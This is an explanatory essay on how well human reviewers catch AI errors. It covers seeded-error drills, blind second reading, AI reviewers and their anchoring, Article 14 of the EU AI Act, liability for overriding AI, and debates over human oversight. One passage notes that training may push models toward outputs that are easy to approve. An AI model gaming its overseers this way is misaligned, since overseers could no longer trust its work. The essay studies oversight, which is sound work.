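Researchers have measured how many planted errors people catch. Anthropic in effect ran a drill when it slipped a dangerous command into coding sessions, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which experts saw an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that were deliberately wrong. The experts objected to 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the right ones. They caught 29% of the ratings that were two points off and 55% of those four points off.

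If the experts had turned every objection into a correction, they would have improved the ratings only where the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time. But they seldom acted on their objections, revising their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% of cases where it was right. An organisation should therefore decide in advance whether to count a planted error as caught when a reviewer doubts it but lets it through.

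### Blind second reading

Seeded errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought to plant. To find real errors that got through, a second person can judge a random sample of the accepted cases without seeing the first reviewer's verdict, and preferably without seeing the AI's answer.

Having a second reader check a sample of accepted outputs for missed errors takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If an AI gets 5% of 10,000 outputs wrong and reviewers miss 30% of those errors, about 150 errors remain among the accepted outputs. A sample of 500 accepted outputs would contain about eight of them, though chance alone could make it three or fourteen. The second reader will also miss some of the errors in the sample.

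If the second reader judges a random sample of all outputs, including rejected ones, the organisation can estimate how many errors both readers missed:

total errors ≈ (errors the first caught × errors the second caught) / errors both caught

Suppose the sample contains 100 errors, each reader catches 70, and their misses are independent. Both readers will catch 49 of the same errors, and 70 × 70 / 49 gives the correct total of 100. But if everyone misses 20 of the errors, two readers who each catch 70 will have about 61 in common, and the estimate falls to 80. The method can't count errors that everyone misses, which is a good reason to hide the AI's answer from the second reader.

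Agreement between readers can be hard to interpret when they give most items the same verdict. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked scientists to judge criticisms that people and AI systems had made of 82 papers. A second scientist independently judged the criticisms of 27 of these papers, 908 in all. The two scientists agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct. But they considered most criticisms correct, so it is hard to say how much of this agreement was due to chance. The expected chance agreement is about 80% under Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance, but only about 21% under the measure the researchers preferred because the verdicts were so lopsided.

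*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record the defects they later find in AI-generated work, how long each took to find, and what kind of human review the work had received. This takes less work than reading everything twice, but it leaves out defects that nobody finds. Companies may also give riskier work a stricter review, which would make strict review look less effective than it is.

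### Dividing the work between reviewers

Two reviewers are less likely to make the same mistake if they see different information. For an emissions figure, one could check the AI's answer against the table, while the other could extract the figure from the table without seeing the answer. A third person would settle any disagreements. The second reviewer's work takes longer, so this arrangement suits a sample of cases or the most important ones. None of the experiments in the previous sections tested this arrangement directly, and both reviewers could still misunderstand the rules in the same way.

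Organisations can also vary how closely people check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between approving every decision, stepping in when something looks wrong, and reviewing overall results. It recommends combining them and reserving case-by-case approval for decisions that are high-value or involve vulnerable people.

An AI can help find the cases worth checking, but reviewers should also check cases it does not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the main American food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the number to 25. Even when the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, the figures were 21 and 27, because it could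 not detect other kinds. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, including that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they are shown.

Brief checks of many outputs can catch more errors than full checks of a few. *Counting the Bandages* reports a test in which an AI reviewer caught 32% of seeded errors with one lookup in the company accounts, 48% with three and all of them with nine. At those rates, one lookup in each of nine faulty drafts would catch about 2.9 errors on average, while nine lookups in one draft would catch one. The test used only 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups, and people may search differently from an AI. Brief checks are a poor choice where a single missed error could be disastrous.

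### AI as the second reviewer

A second AI can read everything at little cost. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several frontier models and two commercial tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

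Litvak did not measure false alarms, which matter a great deal when the material is more accurate. Suppose human reviewers have left 150 errors in 10,000 outputs. An AI that catches 71% of them will find about 107. If it also wrongly flags 5% of about 9,500 correct outputs, it will raise 475 false alarms, and fewer than one in five of its flags will be right. Pooling several systems catches more errors but probably also raises more false alarms.

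An organisation should also test AI reviewers with seeded errors, because their performance varies widely. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. The best systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors, while two openly available models built for reviewing machine-learning papers caught less than 3% of all errors, even in their own field.

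In the study by Kim and colleagues, the AI reviewers raised some useful points that people had missed. About a quarter of their criticisms had no counterpart in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. But criticisms from two AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of the pairs compared, against 3% for two human reviewers, so a panel of AI reviewers offers less variety than its size suggests. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

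Kim and colleagues also had an AI judge whether each criticism was correct. The AI assessed all the criticisms of a paper in one conversation, and its early verdicts influenced later ones. In one case, it concluded that a human reviewer was discussing the wrong paper, then dismissed that reviewer's later comments in nearly identical words, including some that were plainly about the right paper.

The researchers found this pattern by reading the AI's mistakes. They didn't vary the order of the criticisms, so they can't say how often it happens. The AI may also have been reasoning sensibly at first, since some of the comments did seem to belong to another paper. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) provides more controlled evidence. When the information attached to an item included an earlier score, seven of the eight models gave lower scores than they did when that score was left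 out. The effect varied widely and was weakest for code review.

Judging each item in a separate conversation should stop early verdicts from influencing later ones, although the AI then has to reread the document each time. Kim and colleagues also found a weakness that separate conversations would not help with. In 13 cases, the AI judge accepted a criticism that both scientists rejected, usually because it contained precise technical language. An AI had written ten of these criticisms. People similarly tend to accept an answer because it looks like an expert's. This weakness is a particular concern when one AI checks another's work.

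### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output and override the system.

These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the date for systems in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For certain systems covered by product-safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. The original proposal changed the timing but not the content of Articles 9 to 15, as the law firm Kennedys explains in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

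Article 14 does not specify how many errors an overseer may miss, how to measure this, or how to weigh missed errors against needless corrections. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, for which two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other systems, a provider could argue that an on-screen warning makes overseers aware of automation bias, even if they keep missing the same errors. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue more generally that policy discussions confuse oversight with control, which makes both harder to design and evaluate. Article 14 does not require results from seeded errors, though these would be better evidence of effective oversight than training attendance records.

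### Liability for disagreeing with an AI

The AI Act protects the overseer's ability to override an AI, but a doctor who does so may be easier to sue. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on experiments with mock juries by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. When a radiologist had missed an abnormality that an AI had flagged, jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time if it was a brain bleed and 78.7% of the time if it was lung cancer. They sided with the patient less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

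Jurors had some reason to react this way, because an AI's warning should prompt a careful doctor to look again. But such cases reach court only when the doctor was wrong, so jurors don't see the many false alarms that doctors rightly dismissed. Fewer jurors ruled against the doctor when they learned the AI's error rate.

Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and is right about five. If the radiologist orders further tests for all 100, nobody can sue for missing the five, but 95 patients have tests they didn't need. The radiologist would bear much of the cost of a lawsuit, while patients and insurers would bear most of the cost of the tests. Fear of being sued can therefore make a doctor accept the AI's false alarms even without anchoring or excessive trust.

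Mock trials are a limited guide to real ones, and courts have set few precedents. If the results carry over, judge-first review has a problem, because it records every time the doctor disagreed with the AI. That record could protect doctors if it also included their reasons and the AI's false-alarm rate. Bernstein's team also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk. The American Medical Association wants legislation to shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients.

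### Whether human review should remain the main safeguard

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve an agent's work all day get less practice at doing it themselves and lose track of what the agent is doing, so they become less able to catch its mistakes. If developers then treat those approvals as a sign of success, training may favour outputs that are easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues would keep human review, but they want developers and employers to support it with breaks, regular practice without AI, and a rule that nobody approves work they benefit from.

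Their evidence for the loss of skill comes largely from self-reports and research on related tasks, including brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model. It would be stronger if researchers had followed the same reviewers' catch rates for months. In the airport data, by contrast, screeners caught more artificial threats as the years went by. But they may just have learned to recognise the images, and they were still doing the search themselves because their machines did not detect explosives automatically.

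Other critics think better support won't be enough. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people mistake hard cases for easy ones and so ignore an AI's advice when they need it most. He thinks decision makers who recognise this should commit in advance to following the AI. That would improve accuracy where the AI is reliably better than the person. But it would be dangerous if the AI got worse without anyone noticing, as it did in the heart-sound experiment, where it was always wrong by the end.

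*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which discusses policing, argues that general-purpose AI saves time only if people relax their oversight, because a proper check requires the same analysis the AI was supposed to replace. This is a serious problem for an intelligence report that draws on hundreds of documents, but less so where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a reviewer can confirm in seconds that a figure is in the table cell the AI cites, although checking that it is the right figure may take longer.

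Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2026) defend human oversight in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a research seminar. They call oversight "a key safeguard" because a person can notice malfunctions or discriminatory decisions and step in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for making human oversight effective, grew out of the same seminar. Mitchell and colleagues also think nothing can yet replace human oversight. They point out that nobody has shown that better-aligned AI will make it unnecessary, and that agents used for many purposes can fail in ways no test anticipated.

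Much of this disagreement is about what people should do, not whether they should be involved. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that AI agents need more than a human in the loop, and they discuss auditing afterwards and steering as well as real-time monitoring. The case for having a person approve every action is weakest where an automated check performs much better than people do, as Anthropic's did in its coding study. The case is stronger where the right decision depends on values or on facts the AI doesn't have, such as the patient information that helped radiologists more than AI predictions did. Even with an automated check, somebody has to decide which commands count as dangerous and find out what the check misses.
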